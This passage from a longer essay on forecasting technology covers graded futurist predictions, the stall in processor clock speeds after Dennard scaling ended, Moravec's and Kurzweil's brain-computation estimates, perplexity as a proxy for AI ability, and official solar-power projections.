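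The ranking of the three futurists means little. Luu gave Kaku a score of 3% and says it would be 6% if he had given full credit for a forecast he marked half right. Those two figures are consistent only if that half point was Kaku's entire score, out of about 17 forecasts. One more correct forecast would have raised Kaku's score to about 9%, almost level with Dixon's.

Luu was also the only grader, and some of his choices affected the results. He skipped a few of Dixon's forecasts as too easy, which lowered Dixon's score. One was that mainstream television companies would lose prime-time viewers, which had already begun to happen. He counted many of Kaku's failed forecasts about cheap chips as one, which raised Kaku's score. He skimmed the rest of *Futurewise* and thought it no more accurate than the part he graded, but he didn't finish *Visions*.

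In his view, the weak forecasters all applied one or two big ideas to every subject. Dixon's was that the year 2000 would separate "second millennial" from "third millennial" thinking. He even expected fashion designers to avoid anything that looked like the late twentieth century, but that style has since come back.

### Did knowing the field help?

Luu cites Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s as people who forecast well. Yegge, who worked at Amazon and Google, made predictions about computing over roughly the next five to ten years. He scores 7 or 8 out of 9 if being right about the direction is enough, though he thought readers had been too generous. Microsoft's internal memos became public through the legal case against the company. In them, Bill Gates and his colleague Nathan Myhrvold foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, more important than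 any operating system, and saw how Microsoft might lose control of it. The memos give no timelines, so Luu doesn't score them, but he considers their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's and more ambitious.

His explanation is that these people understood in detail how the parts of their industry affected one another, while the futurists had a "cocktail party" understanding of most subjects. Dixon's forecast about phone lines fits this explanation well, since someone who sold phone lines would probably have known why customers wanted a second one. Kaku fits it if expertise has to be in the field being forecast. *Future Implausible*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits him with deep technical understanding, but he was a theoretical physicist writing about chip prices and medicine.

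The comparison is lopsided, however, because forecasters remembered for being right will naturally look good. Luu acknowledges this but replies that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. Yegge also predicted less far ahead than Kaku or Wired, and only about his own industry. Caplan's record suggests that deep knowledge isn't always necessary, because he mostly won by betting against other people's rash claims. That approach is accurate, but it can't give early warning of a big change.

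Understanding a technology is not enough to forecast it well, either. Quartz compares forecasts from the mid-1990s and also concludes that the successful forecasters understood the technology, but one of the worst forecasts it cites came from Clifford Stoll, a computer security expert who knew networks well. In 1995 he dismissed online shopping and said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, as if the internet would always be as clumsy as it was that year.

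Gates, also writing in 1995, described a "wallet PC", a pocket-sized device that would handle messages, show maps and store hundreds of photographs. Like Dixon, he was inferring a product from a trend, since processors were getting smaller and cheaper. But he asked what could replace the things people already carried, whereas Dixon overlooked substitutes. After Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, Steve Ballmer, who by then ran Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that it would win any significant market share.

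## Processor clock speed: a trend whose mechanism ended

Kaku expected silicon chips to keep improving at their old pace until 2020, but clock speed, the measure of progress computer buyers knew best, stalled around 2005. A processor works in step with an electronic clock, which in a 3-gigahertz (GHz) chip ticks 3 billion times a second. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, ran at less than a thousandth of a gigahertz. By 2005 the fastest Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 GHz. A few years earlier, Intel and the wider chip industry had projected 10 to 20 GHz by about 2010, but no ordinary processor has yet reached 10 GHz.

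### Two ways to speed up a clock

Between clock ticks, signals have to pass through a chain of transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Engineers can shorten the time between ticks by making each transistor switch faster, mostly by making it smaller. They can also put fewer transistors in the chain through pipelining, which splits each instruction into more and shorter steps, like adding stations to an assembly line.

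Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues report in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* that clock speeds had risen by nearly 40% a year over the previous decade, and that smaller transistors and deeper pipelines had contributed equally. That is about 18% a year from each.

Pipelining could not keep raising clock speeds indefinitely, because every extra step adds a fixed delay for handing over its result, and beyond some point shorter steps gain little. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, put the practical minimum for a clock cycle at 14 to 16 times the delay of one simple standard circuit, and warned that designers could not keep doubling the clock speed with each generation of chips. Half of the earlier growth in clock speed was therefore about to end, even if transistors kept improving as before.

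### Dennard scaling

The other half depended on a rule from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). They proposed reducing every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, k.

Capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor needs per volt, is proportional to the area of its control electrode divided by the thickness of the insulation underneath. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so capacitance falls by a factor of k. The switching time is the charge divided by the current, or C · V / I. Capacitance (C), voltage (V) and current (I) each fall by a factor of k, so the switching time does too, and the clock can run k times faster.

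A transistor that switches on every tick uses power equal to C · V² · f, where f is the clock speed. After the shrink this becomes

(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k · f) = C · V² · f / k²

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, it uses 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so heat per area stays the same. In a typical generation, k was about 1.4, which gave engineers twice as many transistors in the same area, running 40% faster, with no more heat to remove.

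If the voltage stays fixed, the saving disappears:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² |
| Heat per area | 1 | k² | k |

If voltage stays fixed while clock speed rises, heat per unit area doubles with each generation of chips and is 32 times higher after five. If clock speed also stays fixed, heat per unit area still rises by 40% per generation unless some of the transistors sit idle.

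Voltage all but stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, and if engineers lower the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold, the transistor becomes slow. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows exponentially as the threshold drops. The industry plan in Kahng's slides had the supply voltage falling from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, with the threshold close to zero and a thousand times more leakage. Desktop processors today still need around a volt or more at full speed. At 1.2 volts instead of 0.4, each switch uses nine times as much energy.

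### What the industry projected

In December 2000, Intel presented a tiny experimental transistor. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reports that the company planned to use it in 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. The following June, Intel (2001) promised a billion transistors "running at speeds approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007.

Anyone with the power formula could have checked the first of these claims. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* compares the future chip, with 400 million transistors running at 10 GHz and less than 1 volt, with the Pentium 4 of the time, which had 42 million transistors running at 1.5 GHz and 1.7 volts. The new chip would have about 9.5 times the transistors and 6.7 times the speed. Each transistor would be smaller, with about 0.4 times the capacitance, and at 1 volt the squared voltage would be about 0.35 times as high. Multiplying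 these factors gives roughly 8.5 times the power. The Pentium 4 used about 55 watts, so the 10 GHz chip would have needed well over 400. This estimate is crude because it leaves out leakage and because many of the added transistors would have been memory, which is mostly idle. But the result is so far above what a desktop computer could cool that anyone making the claim needed to explain how the chip would use less power.

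Other forecasts simply extended the trend. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* noted that the previous Intel design had sped up almost ninefold over its life, and inferred that the Pentium 4's design would reach 8 to 10 GHz in five years. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, an engineering text written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, also predicted 10 GHz in five years. It put the trend at a doubling every three years, which would raise 3 GHz to 9.5 GHz over that period.

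The most detailed projections come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a plan that more than 800 engineers from five regions drew up together. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* lists the 1999 figures for two kinds of clock, a local one for a small block of circuits and a slower one for signals that cross the whole chip. Kahng's slides give the local clock from the 2001 edition. All speeds are in GHz, and the last column is the top speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip:

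| Year | 1999 edition, local | 1999 edition, across the chip | 2001 edition, local | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2011 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 11.5 (for 2010) | 3.9 |
| 2014 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 19.3 (for 2013) | 4.4 |
| 2016 | – | – | 28.8 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | about 6 |

The last figure overstates sustained speed, because recent chips reach their top speed only in short bursts on one or two cores. In 2010, IBM was already selling a mainframe processor that ran at 5.2 GHz with elaborate cooling. Neither fact changes the overall trend much. From 2005 to 2026, the top speed of desktop chips rose by a little over 2% a year.

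The 1999 edition's forecast of clock speed in 2005 was within 10% of the actual figure. Two years later, after clock speeds had risen unusually fast, the engineers raised that forecast by almost half, which made it much less accurate. Their forecasts for signals crossing the chip were the closest for the years after 2010, but this was partly luck. Those forecasts were low because the engineers expected slow wires to limit the signals, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising.

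A chart in Kahng's slides shows a more cautious scenario where design improvements stop and only smaller transistors speed up the clock. It reaches 3.4 GHz in 2005, close to the actual speed. After that it still doubles every six years, to 9.6 GHz in 2014, because it assumes that a smaller transistor can always run faster. By 2007 the roadmap's engineers had accepted a limit of about 120 watts per chip. They restarted the projection at 4.7 GHz, with at most a 25% increase per generation, which was still too high.

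### What kept improving

Intel's June 2001 promise combined two projections, and the one about transistors came true in 2006, a year early. Intel slides from that year show that the area of a standard memory cell shrank from 2.45 square micrometres in March 2000 to 0.346 in January 2006, halving about every 25 months while clock speeds were stalling.

People had used "Moore's law" to mean growth in the number of components on a chip, in clock speed, and in the speed of computers generally. The confusion did little harm while Dennard scaling worked, because shrinking transistors improved all three. Moore had written about the number of components, and that trend continued, though it took work to sustain. In 2007 Intel introduced a new insulating material to reduce leakage, which Moore called the biggest change in transistors since the late 1960s.

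The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard's rules, because the chips would have melted. This is right for the decades when engineers also wanted a faster clock every year. Once they gave that up, they could keep adding transistors as long as many of the transistors were idle at any moment.

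Chipmakers used the extra transistors mainly to add cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. The Los Angeles Times (2001) described an early example, IBM's Power4, which had two. Two cores at half the clock speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and because they are slower, they can run at a lower voltage. By the power formula, if the voltage is 20% lower, the pair uses 36% less power. Kahng's slides also cite a rule of thumb that a new, more complex core takes two to three times the area of its predecessor but is only 50% faster, so two simple cores could be a better use of the area.

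But more cores don't help every program. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 16 cores speed it up by a factor of 6.4, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. Programmers also had to rewrite existing programs to benefit from more cores, while a faster clock would have sped them up without changes. Specialised chips rely even more on parallel work instead of clock speed. Nvidia's Blackwell processors for AI, introduced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors, about 5,000 times as many as the first Pentium 4. They run at around 2 GHz, roughly half the speed of the last Pentium 4s.

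### Who saw it coming

Luu, who followed the roadmaps at the time, recalls that semiconductor engineers generally expected Dennard scaling to end soon, and that even undergraduate classes discussed its end, while Kurzweil was projecting faster-than-exponential gains in computing.

Documents from those years partly confirm this. *Clock Rate versus IPC*, a 2000 conference paper by Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, predicted that conventional designs could not keep up their old growth. *Clock Rate Vs. IPC*, a set of course questions from the University of Utah, gives the paper's forecast as 12.5% a year instead of the usual 55%, which over a decade is a factor of about 3 instead of 80. At least one class discussed a limit, since an MIT class saw Olson's (2000) slides, *The End of Conventional Microprocessors*, in September 2000.

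Agarwal and colleagues attributed much of the limit to wires, which don't speed up as they shrink, and Olson also addressed the problem of getting signals across a chip in one clock cycle, so their limit was not quite the one Luu describes. The clearest early warning about heat came from Gelsinger (2001) at Intel. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, he told a conference that February that Moore's law looked likely to continue for another decade but that chips faced "fundamental power limitations". According to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*, he expected chips designed with existing methods to produce more heat per unit area than a nuclear reactor by 2010.

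Intel made its 20 GHz promise four months after that speech. Gerald Marcyk, who directed the research, said in June that his team could extend the scaling for at least three more generations. In November Intel (2001) quoted him as saying, "Smaller and faster just isn't good enough anymore." Yet he still wanted ten times the speed of current chips, again about 20 GHz, but this time with no increase in power. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* shows that Intel was later still aiming for 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade while it looked for ways to deal with the heat. Intel's engineers understood the obstacle and expected to overcome it with new inventions, as they had before.

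Many people outside Intel were no more cautious. *The Revolution Inside the Box*, a computer designer's look back, says that in 2000 the way ahead "seemed clear to many": deeper pipelines and faster clocks. Researchers worried about slow wires largely because they assumed that clocks would become very fast. bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* lists the 10 GHz Pentium 4, but the marketing department was not solely to blame, since the engineers' roadmap had the same number.

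The roadmap was only partly a forecast. Its figures were also targets that suppliers would have to meet to keep the trend going, and Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the roadmap's tensions. Engineers called a requirement that nobody knew how to meet a red brick, and red bricks were increasingly common. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers had "looked mostly in the rear-view mirror".

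Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* repeated the roadmap's numbers without those warnings. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the source note for one of its charts, cites the roadmap's 2002 update for "data from 2001–2016", though more than ten of those years were still in the future when the book came out. Kurzweil had therefore consulted at least the engineers' table. Luu's complaint that he looked at the shape of curves and ignored the mechanism still stands, because the mechanism was visibly failing by then. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004.

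## Computing power as a measure of intelligence

Even a correct forecast of chip speed doesn't establish what computers will be able to do. Two of the best-known forecasters of the 1990s tried to predict this by estimating how much computing the human brain does and when that much would cost $1,000. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated 100 trillion instructions per second, and Kurzweil estimated 20 million billion calculations per second. Both expected hardware that fast to reach that price in the 2020s. Computing did become about as cheap as Moravec's estimate required, and large neural networks gained abilities that many critics had thought out of reach. But neither estimate showed which abilities would arrive, or in what order.

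### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does some processing before it sends signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose it because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He reckoned that it detects edges and movements at a million points in the image, about ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by that:

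1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The last step assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain does as much computation as a cubic centimeter of retina. If Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, his estimate would have been 10¹², a hundred times lower, because he gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. He later explained that he preferred volume because neurons tend to be much larger in the brain than in the retina. That is a reason to expect each brain neuron to do more computation, but it does little to establish how much more.

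Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the chess match as support for his estimate.

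But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so almost any result could have passed this check. In 2009, a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires, performing at a world champion's level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. By his conversion, that speed corresponds to about 1/300,000 of a brain's computing power. Better software had cut the computing needed for the same ability about ten-thousandfold in twelve years.

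### Kurzweil's estimate from connections

Kurzweil counted the brain's parts instead of comparing it with a program. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, gives the sum that he still used nine years later:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This estimate is 200 times Moravec's. It treats each signal at a connection between neurons as one calculation, which is a choice about how much detail matters. One calculation is far too few if a connection's exact chemistry affects thinking, and far too many if a short program could do the job of a large group of neurons, as Moravec assumed.

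Kurzweil's later figures leave a wide choice, with the highest 100,000 times the lowest. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10¹⁶ for imitating what each region of the brain does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in more detail. In a later Q&A, he says that he had derived about 10¹⁴ in that book and used a range up to 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

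### How the price trend turns an estimate into a date

To get a date, both men divided the computing they thought a brain needed by what $1,000 would buy, and asked when a falling price would close the gap. With a constant doubling time, the calculation is

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computing needed / computing available now)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Moravec wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He put the power available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 million instructions per second. From there, 10¹⁴ is a factor of 200,000 away, or 17.6 doublings. The table shows when computers would reach his estimate, and when they would reach one a hundred times smaller or larger:

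| Doubling time | Brain needs 10¹² | Brain needs 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | Brain needs 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2009 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2014 | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2020 | 2033 | 2047 |

Moravec's own date, the 2020s, roughly fits the 18-month pace. A hundredfold error in the estimate takes 6.6 doublings to make up, so it moves the date by about 7 years at the fastest pace and about 13 at the slowest. Kurzweil defended his figure the same way, writing that a factor of 100 would shift the date by about six years. He is right that a fast exponential trend makes the date insensitive to the estimate, but the date then depends almost entirely on the trend.

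His own forecasts show this. In 1992 he started from a specialized computer that was about 150 million times slower than his estimate for the brain. He assumed that every 18 months chips would have twice as many computing elements, each running twice as fast, so total power would grow fourfold. At that rate, the computer would match the brain in 20 years, in 2012. If total power only doubles every 18 months, it would take 41 years, until 2033. By 2001 he had replaced this trend with a formula in which growth itself speeds up, and the same brain estimate gave 2023.

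The 2001 date also depends on Kurzweil's assumption that, from 2000 onward, computers would do the simple calculations of neural networks, and that these would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Without that assumption, the date would have been about 2029 by his own conversion.

Moravec's dates also changed over the years, as he described candidly in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

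| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

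Between the last two forecasts, he raised the computing requirement tenfold and cut the budget to a tenth, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. The date hardly moved because computing prices had been falling faster in the meantime. An unchanged date can look like confirmation of a forecast even when two large changes have cancelled out.

### Did the hardware arrive?

The argument makes three claims, any of which could be false on its own: that the hardware will become available, that hardware is enough for human-level intelligence, and that "human-level" is a single point on a scale. The first is the easiest to check.

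Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than $1,000 at the time Moravec and Kurzweil wrote. The card does about 83 trillion calculations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises about 1,300 trillion, but only with 8-bit numbers and when the card can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros.

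| | Share of Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Share of Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 83% | 0.4% |
| Highest advertised rate | 1,300% | 7% |

Moravec's forecast was close, although the price covers only the graphics card and a graphics calculation isn't quite equivalent to one of his instructions. The hardware fell short of Kurzweil's 2023 target by a factor of 240 on the stricter count and 15 on the generous one. At a doubling time of 18 months, those gaps amount to delays of about twelve and six years. The generous count is arguably fairer to Kurzweil, since he was thinking of simple neural-network calculations.

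Memory fell much further behind. Moravec believed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction they could execute per second, and that brains had the same ratio. His brain-equivalent computer would need 100 terabytes, while the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 4,000 times less. Enough memory chips to make up the difference would have cost roughly $200,000 in 2023, so a computer that met Moravec's standard still cost far more than $1,000.

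AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares how fast brains and computers pass information around, measured by the number of links in a network they can follow per second. It put the brain at between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second, above the supercomputers of the mid-2010s. On Moravec's measure, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had already overtaken the brain in 2005. The two measures therefore give dates at least ten years apart for when supercomputers overtook the brain.

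### Is hardware enough?

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec wrote that growing computing power "paced" the arrival of intelligent machines. His main evidence was what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second because budgets shrank, more groups shared the money, and researchers moved from big shared machines to small ones of their own. He thought AI had stalled because its computers had not become more powerful.

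Chess was the main public exception when most of AI wasn't improving. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs kept getting better. This fits Moravec's theory that a lack of computing power held AI back, but chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which could also explain the progress. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

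The economist Arnold Kling took a similar view in EconLog (2010), arguing that raw power isn't enough for complex problems and that machines are further behind on problems that are more open-ended or require more adaptation. He called it "silly" to expect a working copy of the brain once computers have as many logic gates as the brain has neurons. Blue Gene/L supports his point that power isn't enough. If Moravec's estimate was right, a few laboratories had enough processing power for a human mind from 2005, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Moravec could answer that he had expected supercomputers to be busy with physics, so AI would have to wait for cheaper machines. That scarcity explains why few people tried, but researchers with access to a supercomputer would still have had to work out what program to run.

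Kling's objection is weaker against Kurzweil, who hadn't compared gates with neurons and had repeatedly said that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* quotes his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in which he expected the hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software around 2030. He planned to get the software by copying the brain. Scanners were getting sharper every year, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to map the brain from the inside by 2030.

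Kurzweil noticed that the hardware trend left something out, so he added a second trend, the resolution of brain scans. This trend has the same weakness, because even a sharp picture of every connection would not by itself explain how the brain thinks. Engineers did not need such a picture to build the systems that now converse and write programs. They borrowed a few general ideas from biology for their neural networks, which learned the rest from text.

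If software limits what machines can do, the date when hardware becomes powerful enough is at best the earliest possible date for the capability. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* also raises the possibility that someone finds the "secret sauce" of AI only after the necessary processing power has become cheap and plentiful. Ability would then jump instead of rising with the hardware, and forecasters could not predict the jump from a steady price trend.

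### One scale for intelligence

Any computer can be rated in operations per second, but to rate a person the same way, we must first choose the task. Moravec estimates that a computer needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second to imitate a human, and he puts a human doing a computer's calculations at less than one instruction per second. The same brain therefore scores at least 100 trillion times higher on the first task than on the second, and no single number between the two describes its ability.

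Moravec pictured abilities as a landscape in which height represented difficulty. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks. Computing power was a flood that he expected to cover the peaks within another half century. This picture is much better than a single threshold because it has machines overtaking people in one field after another. But it still makes progress in every field depend on computing power alone, and the heights were guesses. Moravec put social interaction and hand-eye coordination at similar heights, yet fluent chatbots arrived well before robots that could handle unfamiliar objects as deftly as people do.

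Kurzweil applied the same scale to all of humanity. He multiplied his brain estimate by 10 billion people, called the result of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second "one Human Race capability", and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2049. This total leaves out what people know, how they divide the work and whether they agree, which also affect what they achieve together. His date of 2045 for the singularity, the point at which he expected progress to become too fast for unaided humans to follow, has a similar basis. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as a hardware projection combined with a guess at how much computing power it would take to transform society.

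Experts also disagree about what it means for a computer to be as capable as the brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was asked when computers would reach that point. He changed the question to when they would be recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that it would take well over 100 years. Someone who only wanted a computer to pass a bar exam could accept his answer and still expect success within a decade, because the two forecasts have different targets. Knowing when computers will reach 10¹⁶ operations per second would not show whether either forecast is right.

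### Perplexity and the missing labels

Forecasters of language models have a more direct metric than hardware. A language model works by giving a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. Testers take a text of N words, note the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and calculate

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

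A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 words each time. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over the two words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would score 1.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, uses perplexity to explain the limits of trend forecasts. According to the page, a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but nobody knows which future level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill, so researchers have to train the model to find out. Nor does anyone know where on such a graph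 a system would become dangerous. New training methods can also make the graph irrelevant.

A model can improve greatly at one skill with almost no change in its overall perplexity. Suppose one word in 10,000 of the test text is a chess move, and a model's perplexity on those moves falls from 20 to 5. Its overall perplexity falls by about 0.014%, far too little to notice on a graph. A less interesting improvement, such as better guesses about common phrases, could lower overall perplexity more.

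Some abilities are predictable, so the argument goes slightly too far if it means that none are. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used much smaller models to predict both how well GPT-4 would predict text and how many of a set of programming problems it would solve. But some of the smaller models could already solve a few problems of the same kind, so the researchers could measure the link between training and ability and extend it. They still found some other abilities difficult to predict, and for an ability that no earlier model has, there is no data to fit a trend to.

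### What the critics missed

AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* is skeptical of grand claims for AI but accepts much of the argument for the importance of hardware. By its account, a 1986 paper already contained almost all the core techniques that make deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) work well, but the computers and datasets of the 1980s were too small to show it. For decades, skeptics told researchers what neural networks could never do, and the researchers later proved many of them wrong.

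That history fits Moravec's account of the big freeze better than McCarthy's call for breakthroughs. It also weakens Kling's case, which relied on Fortner's essay about the plateau in speech recognition. That plateau soon ended, partly because processors got faster. Mark Bahner, one of Kling's readers, objected at the time that massive hardware gains could make up for a lot, and admitted that this was his bias. Neural networks trained with still more computing power later learned to translate, answer open-ended questions and write working programs. Kling had expected machines to be furthest behind on such open-ended problems.

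Moravec even foresaw that large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in robots, would learn from huge sets of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into cheaper machines. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about a century to do that, but one 1,000 times as powerful would need about five weeks. The total computing used in training, which neither brain estimate measures, turned out to matter at least as much as the speed of the machine that runs the finished program.

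Computing power was therefore an informative proxy, and it was a mistake to dismiss it. It is hard to tell how much it contributed to progress, because developers increased computing power, training data and research effort at the same time, and also changed the design of the networks. A forecaster in 2000 who trusted the hardware trend would have been right to expect large gains from machine learning, but could not have used the trend to predict that machines would write essays before they could do housework.

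### A test for proxies

A proxy deserves trust if it moved with its target in the past, did so over the range that the forecast covers, and would continue to do so once people pursue the proxy for its own sake.

Moravec had some evidence that ability rises with computing power. In robot vision, a million instructions per second were enough to track a white line, 10 million to follow a complex patch of gray, and 100 million to follow a road. Programs that took about an hour on slow computers suggested that 10 billion would let a robot pick out objects from clutter in real time. "The data fades there", he wrote. His estimate for the brain is 10,000 times higher, so he was extending the relationship well beyond his data, and from vision to abilities such as language, planning and social life. Kurzweil's formula used only computer speeds and prices, not measurements of ability.

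Chipmakers compete on calculations per second, and they can raise the advertised rate by using shorter numbers and counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips, as the RTX 4090 illustrates. Some of the increase is real progress, because neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. But an advertised rate 16 times higher doesn't make a program 16 times as capable, and a forecaster who switches to the new way of counting partway through a graph will see a leap that is due in large part to the switch.

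Perplexity does better than computing power on past evidence, since models that predict text better have usually been more capable too, but it is just as easy to spoil as a measure. A developer who trains a model on the test text can push its perplexity on that text close to 1 while the model learns nothing of general use. The same risk applies to scores on tests of ability. AI as Normal Technology criticizes machine-learning researchers' habit of declaring a problem solved once a system does well on a laboratory test, although engineers in other fields often need another five or ten years to turn a working prototype into a mass-market product.

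## Solar power: a trend that beat the experts

Solar power is the best-known case of a simple trend outperforming expert judgement. Panel prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, and annual installations rose almost every year until 2025. For most of that time, professional forecasters expected the growth in installations to level off almost immediately. People who extended the price trend made much more accurate forecasts, and some also calculated their likely error.

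### Projections that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes an annual World Energy Outlook with several scenarios for the coming decades. For years, its main scenario showed solar installations staying roughly flat or declining from the latest figure. The next edition would start from a higher figure and again show little or no growth.

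The table compares some of these projections with what happened. The IEA's projections from 2016, 2018 and 2025 come from Pulse Ghana, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and those of two commercial forecasters come from PV Tech. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, measured for solar as output in full sunlight.

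| Projection | Solar added per year | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2016 | About 50 GW, levelling out from 2017 | About 100 GW in 2017 |
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | Declining to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124 to 157 GW in 2021 | Roughly 170 to 180 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | No more than 125 GW through 2024 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 | 655 GW in 2025 |
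| IEA's two scenarios, 2025 | Average of 540 to 650 GW until 2035 | About 556 GW expected in 2026 |

The 2022 figure comes from researchers at LUT University in Finland, who reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarized their findings in pv magazine. The scenario it belongs to had more solar than any other in those outlooks. That scenario worked backward from the goal of ending net emissions by 2050, and the world nearly matched its 2040 peak 15 years early. The IEA's analysts did badly with solar, which was growing fast from a small base, but the researchers found that their projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate.

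### Why the scenarios went flat

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, attributes the flat projections to an assumption about policy. In the main scenario of the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, governments kept their current policies and renewed them when they expired. In a weaker scenario the policies lapsed, and in a stronger one governments added new policies. In the 2017 edition, yearly installations in 2040 were almost twice as high in the main scenario as in the weaker one, and about twice as high in the stronger scenario as in the main one. Koomey infers that the model treated policy as the main cause of solar growth, so yearly installations stayed flat when policy didn't change.

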